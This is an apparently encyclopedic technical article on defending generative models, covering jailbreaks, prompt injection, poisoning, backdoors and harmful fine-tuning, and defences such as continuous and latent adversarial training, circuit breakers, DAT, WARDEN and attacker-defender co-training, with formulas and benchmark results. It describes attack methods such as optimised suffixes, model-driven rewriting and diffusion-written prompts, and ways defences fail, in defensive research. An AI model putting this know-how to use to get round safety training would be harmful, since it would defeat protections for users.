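# Adversarial training, attack detection and recovery for large language models, GANs and diffusion models

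## Generative models, the attacks on them and the three defences

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new text, images or other data resembling its training data. Language models write text, while diffusion models and generative adversarial networks (GANs) mostly make images. Developers usually restrict what a released model will produce, and attackers try to bypass these restrictions or plant misbehaviour of their own. Defenders respond in three ways. Adversarial training teaches a model to behave correctly on inputs or internal states altered to make it fail. Detection means spotting an attack, ideally while it runs, and blocking it. Recovery means restoring safe behaviour after an attack has succeeded, whether within a response, in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or in the surrounding system.

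More research has gone into attacks than into defences. *Safety at Scale* (2025), a survey of 574 technical papers on large models and the agents built from them, found that 60% of the work is on attacks. This is partly because an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while a defender has to cover all of them.

### How the three families produce output

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, whose intermediate results are called activations. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Tokens are discrete, but embeddings and activations can be changed by any amount, and some forms of adversarial training depend on that. The model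 receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, including the developer's instructions, the user's question and any web page the user wants summarised.

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in steps. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) made the method practical. Its training procedure takes a real image $x_0$, picks a random step $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so almost nothing of the image is left by the last step. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and repeats, running the network 1,000 times in total. This model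 took no text prompt, but text-to-image systems add a text encoder, whose embeddings of the prompt steer the noise prediction at each step.

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator turns random noise into an image in a single pass. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. Training alternates between the two, so that each improves against the other. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues) compares them to counterfeiters and police. After training, the generator makes images without the discriminator.

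### When an attack strikes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard reference for the vocabulary. It lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks against predictive systems, and adds a fourth class, misuse, for generative ones. Privacy attacks try to extract secrets and need a different kind of defence. Attacks that try to change a model's behaviour can usefully be grouped by whether they act on the input, the training data or the weights after release.

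Attacks on the input do not change the model. A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce content its developers trained it to refuse. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) formalise this as transforming a request that the model would refuse into another prompt. The attack succeeds if a judge finds that the response fulfils the original request. The judge compares the response with the original request because the transformation may have made the wording unrecognisable. The attacks they catalogue range from automated searches guided by the model's output probabilities to conversations that build up over many turns.

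A prompt injection is an attack on the user, in which someone else hides an instruction in data that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to override the user's request. This is possible because the model reads instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in the architecture forces it to distinguish commands from other text.

Image generators can also be attacked through their prompts. Concept erasure changes a generator so that it no longer produces a chosen subject or style, and an attacker then looks for a prompt that brings it back. Such prompts can exist when erasure has broken the link between the usual words and the image but left the network able to produce it. A plain GAN takes only noise and perhaps a category label, so an attacker has much less input to manipulate. GAN hybrids are more exposed. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017)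 reports attacks on variational autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it, and on a hybrid of these with a GAN. In both, altered inputs produced surprisingly different outputs.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning data, and *Safety at Scale* groups the two together for model families that are subject to both. They pose different problems for a defender, though, because ordinary testing may reveal general misbehaviour, while a backdoored model can pass every test that doesn't contain the trigger.

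Harmful fine-tuning, which comes last in a model's life, is further training of a released or hosted model that removes its safety behaviour, on purpose or by accident. It can happen without an attacker, when a customer adapts a model to a new task and the model stops refusing harmful requests as a result. Xu and colleagues leave out attackers who can fine-tune the model or reach its training data, so their tests don't show whether a defence works against either kind of attacker.

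### What the attacker can see

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, what the attacker can see and change, and the resources available. Attackers fall into three groups by what they can see. An attacker with the full weights can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the output, and use them to search for an input that makes the model fail. An attacker who sees output scores, such as the probability of each token, can try changes to the input and keep those that move the scores closer to a failure. An attacker who sees only the output text has little other information to work with.

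*Safety at Scale* draws the second distinction for image classifiers, between attacks that use the full vector of probabilities and attacks that use only the top few classes. Hiding the probabilities slows the attacker's search but is weak protection by itself, because the attacker can prepare the attack on a surrogate, a similar model with open weights, and then use it on the target. Most of the jailbreaks in Xu and colleagues' catalogue need only the ordinary chat window or programming interface.

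What defenders can do also depends on their access to the model. A company that uses a model through an API can filter its inputs and outputs, but cannot retrain it or read its activations. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the developer's filters, so any remaining protection has to be built into the weights.

### The adversarial training objective

Adversarial training has a compact mathematical form:

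$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

$x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct answer and $\theta$ is the model's weights. The loss $L$ grows as the model's answer gets worse. $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes that the threat model allows. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages the worst-case loss over the data, so a few inputs can remain badly exposed even when the average is low.

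Adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues had found that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture make a network misclassify it. They had tried adding such pictures to the training data, but their search was too slow for extensive use. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single gradient step and trained on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still failed on 86.2% and 90.4% of the attacked images. This control is the best argument for having a maximum in the formula, because it shows that training has to use changes found by a search and that random ones barely help. The 17.9% measures resistance to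 the same one-step attack that supplied the training images, so it is less reassuring than it looks. When the trained network did misclassify an attacked image, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, based training on the min-max problem and used a stronger attack for the inner maximisation. Their search takes many small gradient steps and, after each one, pulls the image back inside $\Delta$, which in their experiments meant that no pixel could change by more than a fixed amount. The network then trains on the attacked images in place of the originals. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, accuracy was more than 89% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. When the attacker had no direct access to the network and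 had to transfer attacks from another one, accuracy rose to more than 95% and 64%, respectively.

Mądry and colleagues claim to guarantee that no permitted change fools the network if the adversarial loss is small. This is true by definition, provided that the search has found the maximum loss. As evidence that it comes close, they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points on each image tested, and it ended at very similar losses. They conjecture that other attacks using only gradients would do little better, but concede that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. The guarantee does not cover changes outside $\Delta$.

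This last condition becomes the main difficulty once the method moves to generative models. The research continues from earlier work on images, and Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), covers both altered images and jailbreaks. But for a language model, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ may be a refusal, and $\Delta$ ought to contain every rewording that a person might try, which nobody can list. Researchers instead use something they can search, such as known attack prompts, the output of an automated attacker, or small changes to the embeddings and activations. With each of these substitutes, the attacks in training differ from the attacks in use.

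### The other meaning of "adversarial"

The word in "generative adversarial network" refers to something else. The GAN objective is also a min-max problem:

$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

where $G$ is the generator, $D$ the discriminator and $z$ the random noise. The resemblance to the previous formula is real, and it misled people early enough that Goodfellow and Pouget-Abadie's GAN paper already warns against the confusion. As *A New Perspective on Stabilizing GANs training* (2020) explains, the difference lies in what the maximum ranges over. In adversarial training it ranges over changes to an input. In a GAN it ranges over the weights of the discriminator, a second network that the developer built and controls. The contest is a method for learning to make images, and no hostile outsider figures in it.

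A GAN has no special protection against attackers, and its discriminator is not an attack detector. In the ideal outcome, the generator's images match the real data exactly and the discriminator outputs one half for every image, so its output can't distinguish one image from another. Real training is not guaranteed to reach this outcome, because the usual conditions for convergence fail with neural networks, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

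GANs and adversarial training are sometimes combined. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) trains a classifier against a generative network that produces attacks, as a defence. *Improving the Speed and Quality of GAN by Adversarial Training* (2020) uses altered inputs to help a GAN converge and produce better images, rather than to defend it against attacks.

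### Measuring attacks and defences

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack targets on which the attack obtains the forbidden result, under a stated budget and judge. If an attack works once in a hundred independent tries on average, its ASR is 1% for an attacker with one try and about 63% for an attacker with a hundred. A judge that counts any response other than a refusal as a success will report a higher ASR than one that checks whether the answer would be useful. Xu and colleagues add that a single ASR does not show whether an attack works reliably from run to run, and that two attacks with the same ASR may exploit different weaknesses and so need different remedies.

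A system that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so ASR means little without a measure of harm to ordinary users, such as over-refusal, which is refusing or blocking harmless requests. Operators of a deployed detector also watch its flag rate, the share of all traffic it blocks. Flag rates have to be very low because attacks are rare. If one request in 10,000 were an attack and the detector blocked one in 1,000, at least nine of every ten blocked requests would be harmless, even if it caught every attack.

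The measure that most often misleads is an ASR from static attacks, which are fixed in advance without knowledge of the defence under test. A low ASR under these attacks shows only that the defence stops existing attacks. Adaptive attacks are designed or optimised against a particular defence by a tester who studies it and searches for its weak points, and only they come near to what a determined opponent would do.

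### Which defence can act on which attack

The choice between training and detection often depends on how much computing and time each needs. Training puts the protection into the weights and adds little computation to each answer, but each model must be trained separately. Filters can be moved from model to model, but they add computation and delay to every request. Xu and colleagues sort jailbreak defences into five groups by the point at which they act: filters on the prompt, safety instructions placed before it, fine-tuning, intervention while the model writes, and filters on the finished response. The list does not include repairing damaged weights, as expected for attacks that never alter them. For poisoning, backdoors and harmful fine-tuning, repair is often the main hope.

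| Attack | Adversarial training | Detection | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Yes: train the model to refuse under attack | Yes: check prompts, activations and responses | Partly: stop the response midway and close the gap; text already delivered stays out |
| Prompt injection | Yes: train the model to ignore instructions in data | Yes: check incoming data and the actions the model proposes | Partly: reverse the actions that are reversible |
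| Prompt that recovers an erased concept | Yes: erase the concept while searching for prompts that restore it | Yes, if the operator controls the service: check prompts and finished images | Partly: repeat the erasure against the new prompts |
| Poisoning | Limited: the corruption enters through the training data itself | Yes: screen the data before training | Yes: retrain, or remove the effect of the bad data |
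| Backdoor | Limited: helps only if the search comes near the trigger | Yes: look for the trigger in inputs or reconstruct it from the model | Yes: remove the behaviour from the weights |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Partly: train the model before release to resist later changes | Hosted models only: screen the customer's data and test the result | Yes for an owner who wants the safety back; no for a copy in an attacker's hands |

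## Training a language model to refuse harmful requests under attack

Ordinary safety training teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests as people usually phrase them, and a jailbreak gets around this by putting the request in another form. Adversarial training searches for such forms and trains the model to refuse them too. The methods published since 2024 differ mainly in where they apply the search and which requests they start from.

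### The training loop

Every training example needs a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, generated these with three open models. One wrote the requests, one tuned for helpfulness wrote the harmful answers, and one wrote the refusals. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, took their requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful behaviours, and used the same one-line apology as the refusal for every request.

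The attack in the inner step searches for the change $\delta$ that makes $\hat y$ most probable. It aims at a particular answer because that is what someone attacking a chat model wants, whereas an attacker of an image classifier may accept any wrong label. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried an attack that only steers the model away from the refusal. Training against it protected the model about as well as training against the targeted attack for some jailbreaks, and much less well for others.

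The outer step updates the weights. In continuous adversarial training (CAT), the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, it minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(u,a)}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid u)\big]$$

where $p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)$ is the probability of the refusal when the model reads the attacked request. The first bracket raises this probability and lowers that of the harmful answer. The last term covers a retain set of ordinary questions $u$ and answers $a$, with no attack present. Without it, a model can satisfy the rest of the formula by refusing everything. Mazeika and colleagues had already found such a term necessary for R2D2, the text-based method that they published with HarmBench in 2024.

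The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the harmful-answer term long after the answer has become practically impossible. Xhonneux and colleagues add cut-offs to prevent this. Sheshadri and colleagues instead minimise $-\log(1-p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta))$, which flattens out as the probability approaches zero. Xhonneux and colleagues had tried that form and could not get a model that was both robust and useful, so the right choice seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

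A retain set also pulls the model toward the set's answers, which may be worse than the model's own. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty avoids this by comparing the model with a frozen copy of the original on ordinary prompts and penalising any shift in the next-token probabilities. Sheshadri and colleagues used a retain set for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and a KL penalty for the stronger Llama 3. They found that the KL penalty generally preserved performance better.

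Xhonneux and colleagues' other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It computes the margin

$$h=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{p_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

where $\theta_0$ is the frozen original, and minimises $(h-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$. The margin grows as the refusal gains on the harmful answer. Once it reaches the target $\frac{1}{2\beta}$, overshooting costs as much as falling short, so the pressure to refuse more strongly stops there.

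With different examples, the same loop can also teach a model to ignore injected instructions, which have a section of their own.

### Text, embeddings or internal layers

R2D2 attacks the text itself, using a search called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) that relies on gradients to choose tokens for a suffix after the request. An attacker could type the resulting string, so this is the kind of training attack closest to a real one. It is also very slow. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes through the model for a single attack, compared with 10 of each for CAT. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT, and a full R2D2 run needed 299 times the computation of a CAPO run.

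CAT is fast because it changes the embeddings and leaves the tokens alone. It takes ten small steps in the direction that makes the harmful answer more likely:

$$\delta^{t+1}=\delta^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

It keeps each token's shift within a radius of 5 to 10% of the average embedding length. The shifted embeddings generally match no real token, so users can't type them, and it was unclear whether training against them would help the model resist text attacks.

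The training helped on five open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded on 40% of requests against Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2 and on 10% against the CAT version. PAIR still succeeded often against the CAT versions of Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B, and every one of these rates comes from only 40 requests. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran the CAPO training without an attack, they saw no gain in robustness, so searching for an attack matters, as it did in Goodfellow and colleagues' early experiments with digits. Searching with a single large step instead of ten gave comparable robustness.

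Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack further into the model. In a typical setting from Sheshadri and colleagues, the attack adds a vector to the activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the vector's length (its L2 norm) at each layer. It optimises the additions at all four layers together, using the defender's loss with the harmful and harmless labels swapped, and changes only the positions that hold the request. Activations are thought to represent meaning more abstractly than words do, so training at that level may remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly than ordinary fine-tuning, which often just suppresses it. For the same reason, LAT is a candidate for removing backdoors, a use covered in a later section.

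Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with embedding attacks and tested the result on Llama3-8B. The success rate of optimised suffixes fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of attacks that write the opening words of the model's answer fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. Refusal training without any attack lowered these rates to 3.9% and 13.5%, so much of the gain came from the refusal examples. The combined method also lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%. It took nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. The gap was much smaller in processor hours, where R2D2 took about 36 times as many as LAT.

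These success rates depend heavily on the judge. PAIR's success rate against Llama3-8B without adversarial training was 8.9% under the judge that Sheshadri and colleagues preferred and 54% under HarmBench's. They estimate that, in some cases, most of the successes recorded under even the stricter judge are false positives. Comparisons within one table are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

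*MixAT* (2025) combines text attacks and embedding attacks in one training run, after finding that models trained on only one kind generalise worse. Its text attacks include paraphrases of the harmful requests. Its running time is comparable to CAT's. The next section covers a more elaborate method, in which an attacker learns by reinforcement learning alongside the defender.

### Circuit breakers

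Circuit breakers have the same purpose but use no attacker in training. The method, from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), fine-tunes a model until its activations on harmful content are orthogonal to (point in unrelated directions from) those of the original model. The model should then be unable to continue the harmful text, whatever prompt led to it, so the developer doesn't need to anticipate the attack.

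A retain set keeps the model's activations on other text from changing. Leaving refusals out of that set made the model more robust but less capable. When a circuit breaker takes effect, the activations often become much larger, so an operator with access to them can see that it was triggered.

The robustness of circuit breakers is in dispute. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) argues that the original tests may have overestimated the defense's resistance to attacks that can change the embeddings without limit, and reports a 100% success rate for a modified attack of this kind.

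In Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), circuit breakers generally did worse than every other defence on four models, because the fluency of the answers fell close to zero on three of them. But the judge rated fluency on replies to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are designed to disrupt, so the low scores may partly reflect the method working as intended. LAT reached higher peak safety than the paper's own defence on three of the four models. However, the paper's defence adjusts activations while the model writes, so an operator can make it stronger or weaker, whereas the strength of LAT is fixed once training ends.

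### Why embedding attacks help against text attacks

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the first theoretical explanation of why CAT works. They use the theory of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In their setup, the prompt contains $N$ examples, each a list of numbers $x_i$ with the answer $y_i=w^\top x_i$. The vector $w$ changes from task to task, and the model must predict the answer for a new $x$ from the examples alone.

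Their model is a stripped-down transformer with one linear attention layer, which receives its inputs through an embedding matrix $W$. During training, an attacker may shift the embedding of each example by up to a radius $r$. During testing, the attacker changes the last $M$ raw inputs by up to $\rho$ each, which stands in for a suffix added to a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the error under this second attack is at most

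$$\mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+r^4}\right)+\mathcal{O}(1)$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. The training radius $r$ appears only in the denominator, so training against a stronger embedding attack lowers the upper bound on the error that an input attack can cause. Intuitively, the embedding matrix turns any change to the input into a shift of the embedding, so a model that withstands every shift up to a certain size also withstands the input changes that produce those shifts.

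This explanation is plausible, but it falls short of a proof about chat models. The proof covers a regression task and replaces the real training objective with an upper bound that is easier to solve. The constant at the end of the formula doesn't shrink as the training attack gets stronger. The singular values are those of the trained matrix, so they may change with $r$, and the ceiling is certain to fall only if they don't.

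The formula favours an embedding matrix whose singular values are neither very large nor very small. To test this, Fu and Wang trained models using CAT with an added penalty on the spread of these values. On Llama-2-7B, the penalty reduced the success rate of optimised suffixes from 23.6% to 15.6%, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 2.4%, another suffix attack succeeded more often, and answer quality dropped sharply. Making the penalty up to five times as heavy had little consistent effect, which Fu and Wang attribute to the optimiser. The experiment gives the theory only weak support.

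### Distributional adversarial training

All these methods search near a fixed list of harmful requests. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that this list is the main weakness, because models trained this way withstand elaborate attacks but still comply with simple rewordings of harmful requests. They distinguish optimisation error, where the inner attack misses the worst change near a given prompt, from approximation error, where the training prompts cover too little of what people might write. CAT, LAT and MixAT mostly address optimisation error.

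Distributional adversarial training (DAT) generates its training prompts with a diffusion language model. Because such a model can fill in missing text anywhere in a sequence, it can start from a harmful answer and propose requests that fit it. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidate prompts for each of 100 behaviours and kept the 16 most effective for each. They then ran continuous adversarial training (CAT) on these 1,600 prompts, with a KL penalty to preserve ordinary performance.

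They tested the models on 100 behaviours from JailbreakBench, another public collection, using five types of attack. The table gives their results for Llama3-8B in percent. An attack counts as successful on a behaviour if any of its attempts works. Random edits and repeated asking each get up to 1,000 attempts. The last column comes from XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.

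| Training | Optimised suffix | Rewriting by a model | Random edits | Repeated asking | Diffusion-written prompts | Any of the five | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
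| Diffusion-written prompts, no embedding attack | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

CAT does very well in the first four columns, but diffusion-written prompts succeed on 88% of the behaviours. The any-of-five column matters most because an attacker can choose whichever method works. DAT has by far the lowest figure in that column, at 36%, and on Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Alibaba, it reached 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT and 93% for CAT.

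The comparison favours DAT, though, because the sampling method that produced the diffusion-written test prompts also supplied its training data. DAT's lead comes entirely from those prompts, since it is no better than MixAT overall on the first four attacks. It probably did not just memorise the prompts, because the test behaviours came from a different collection, but it had still trained on this kind of attack. Against an attack as unfamiliar to it as this one was to CAT, DAT might fail as badly as CAT did. The older methods' failures are more solid evidence than DAT's lead, because none of those methods had trained on these prompts. Hu and colleagues also found that diffusion-written prompts devised against one model worked on others much more often than optimised suffixes did, which suggests that the prompts exploit weaknesses common to many models.

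The row without an embedding attack supports the split into two errors. Broad prompts alone stopped most diffusion-written attacks but left the model open to random edits, and CAT alone did the reverse. The quality of the prompts mattered as well as their variety. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective candidates for each behaviour, the model resisted 39% of diffusion-written attacks, compared with 78% for the 16 most effective and 46% for a single effective prompt.

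That 78% means an attack success rate of 22%, but the main table gives 32% for what should be the same training. Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the models in the smaller experiments were more cautious overall. They answered about 40% of the XSTest requests, compared with 46.4% for the DAT model in the table, and a model that refuses more requests in general will also refuse more attacks. If so, the 22% shows the benefit of adding prompts but shouldn't be treated as DAT's result.

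Hu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for using generated prompts:

$$\left|\mathcal{R}_{pop}-\mathcal{R}_{diff}\right|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

$\mathcal{R}_{pop}$ is the average worst-case loss over the prompts that go with harmful answers in natural language, and $\mathcal{R}_{diff}$ is the same average over prompts from the diffusion model. $M$ is a cap on the size of the loss. $\varepsilon$ limits the average total variation distance between the two prompt distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. For any one harmful answer, the average losses under the two distributions differ by at most $2M$ times this distance, because the loss lies between $-M$ and $M$. Averaging over all harmful answers then gives a bound of $2M\varepsilon$ on the difference between the two risks. With $M = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, they could differ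 by at most 2.

The bound is correct, but it doesn't cover everything DAT needs. Hu and colleagues do not measure $\varepsilon$. They also keep only the most effective candidates, so the training prompts no longer follow the distribution in the theorem. An average over natural prompts is also a poor guide to how the model will respond to an attacker who searches for exceptions.

### Giving more weight to hard examples

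WARDEN, from Zhang, Birrell and colleagues' *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), keeps the prompts and the attack of an existing method and changes how the losses add up. CAT and its relatives average the loss over all examples, so a few requests on which the model fails badly can disappear among many on which it does well. WARDEN assumes instead that an opponent may shift weight toward the hard examples, as long as the new weighting stays within a KL distance $\eta$ of the even one. The resulting objective is

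$$\min_{\theta}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\lambda\eta+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)$$

$L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\kappa$ is a small constant for numerical stability. In effect, each example gets a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 55% of the weight when $\lambda+\kappa$ is 10 and 88% when it is 1. One version of WARDEN learns $\lambda$ along with the model, and another recalculates the best value at every step.

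The largest gain came on Mistral-7B, where WARDEN with a recalculated $\lambda$ cut CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, while the share of harmless queries answered fell only from 97.5% to 95%. CAPO was a weak starting point, since it had left Mistral-7B answering 67.5% of harmful requests made without a jailbreak. WARDEN reduced that to 32.5%. Plain CAT already had an average attack success rate of 10% on the same model, and WARDEN lowered it to about 6%. The improvement to CAPO depended heavily on how $\lambda$ was set. With $\lambda$ fixed at 5, CAPO's attack success rate was 53.6%, which is worse than without WARDEN.

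Some of the lowest attack success rates came with heavy over-refusal. On Llama3-8B, no attack succeeded against the version of CAT that learns $\lambda$, but it answered only 65% of harmless queries, while retrained CAT without WARDEN answered all of them. On Zephyr-7B, WARDEN lowered CAPO's attack success rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless queries answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The trade-off was much better in other cases. Recalculating $\lambda$ for CAT on Llama3-8B lowered the attack success rate from 6.3% to 4.5%, and the model still answered every harmless query.

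Differences of that size are hard to trust, because the tests cover only 40 harmful behaviours. An attack that works on 7% of behaviours would still fail on all 40 about one time in twenty, so a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. Retraining also adds noise. Optimised suffixes worked 2.5% of the time against the released CAT version of Llama3-8B and 22.5% of the time against the version that Zhang and colleagues retrained from public code.

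The tests also leave out diffusion-written prompts, the attack that broke CAT and MixAT in Hu and colleagues' experiments. WARDEN has no obvious way to stop these prompts, since it can only reweight examples already in the training set. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks that differ substantially from those examples. A natural next step would be to test WARDEN combined with DAT's broader prompts.

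### The cost in over-refusal

In Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama3-8B, DAT lowered the share of harmless XSTest requests answered by 20 percentage points but barely changed the MMLU score, at 63.9% against 63.8%. A developer who checked only MMLU could therefore miss that the model had started refusing more harmless requests. CAT, LAT and MixAT lowered the share answered by about as much. Circuit breakers' training data included XSTest, so their apparent lack of a drop can't be compared with the other results.

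Xhonneux and colleagues explain part of the gap between the two kinds of test. Knowledge tests such as MMLU usually leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks where a user's message begins and ends, while safety tests include it. A model can therefore refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well on MMLU. One example is the version of Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2, which refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one if the user asked politely. Most of the HarmBench requests in its training were blunt commands, so it had learned to refuse that style as well as harmful content. CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer harmless commands, though they showed some of the same sensitivity to phrasing.

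CAT can also worsen a model's answers to ordinary instructions. Fu and Wang had a judge compare each model's answers with those of an older reference model. The original Mistral-7B won 91% of these comparisons and the CAT version won 16%. For Llama-3.1-8B the figure fell from 86% to 46%, and for Qwen2.5-7B only from 91% to 77%. Developers can't assume that CAT will do the same damage to one model as to another.

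Developers can adjust the balance between safety and usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a larger attack radius makes a model more robust but less useful, and at the extreme they produced highly robust models with no usefulness. Hu and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty and the number of attack steps, and found that DAT resisted diffusion-written prompts better than CAT or MixAT at every level of helpfulness. When they tuned DAT to answer nearly as many harmless requests as the original Llama3-8B, it was still about as robust as the earlier methods, but diffusion-written prompts had succeeded against those methods on at least 77% of behaviours.

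## Training a defender and an attacker together

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks tends to resist those attacks and fail on others, as models trained with CAT and MixAT did on diffusion-written prompts. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, attribute this to dataset size. Human testers, prompted models and real incidents supply a limited number of attacks, so a model soon overfits to their patterns and remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. The model also learns little more from a fixed set once it refuses every attack in it.

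Co-training replaces the set of attacks with a second language model, the attacker, that proposes attacks. A judge scores the results, and reinforcement learning updates the attacker and defender in turn. When the defender learns to resist one kind of attack, the attacker gets no more reward for it and has to find another.

### One round of co-training

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe a complete method from Microsoft called AdvGRPO. In its simplest version, with one message per attack, a round goes like this:

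1. The software draws a harmful request from a public collection, and the attacker writes eight different prompts intended to get it answered.
2. The defender answers each prompt.
3. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 10 for relevance to the request ($a$), harm ($c$) and detail ($d$). The attack reward is $A=a(c+d)/200$, so ratings of 10, 8 and 6 earn 0.7 and a refusal earns close to nothing. The judge also scores the attacker's own prompt, with half the weight.
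4. The attacker's weights change while the defender's stay frozen. After ten such steps they swap.
5. For the next ten steps only the defender learns. Half of its requests are attacks, for which it earns $1-A$. The other half are harmless, and there it earns $H=ad/100$, so a defender that refused everything would earn nothing on half its training.

The update rule is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares attempts at the same request. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the weight $(r_i-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive weight more likely and those with negative weight less likely. If one attack in eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the success gets a weight of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. AdvGRPO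 normalises each kind of score separately before adding them up, because otherwise a score that varies little would have little effect on the weight.

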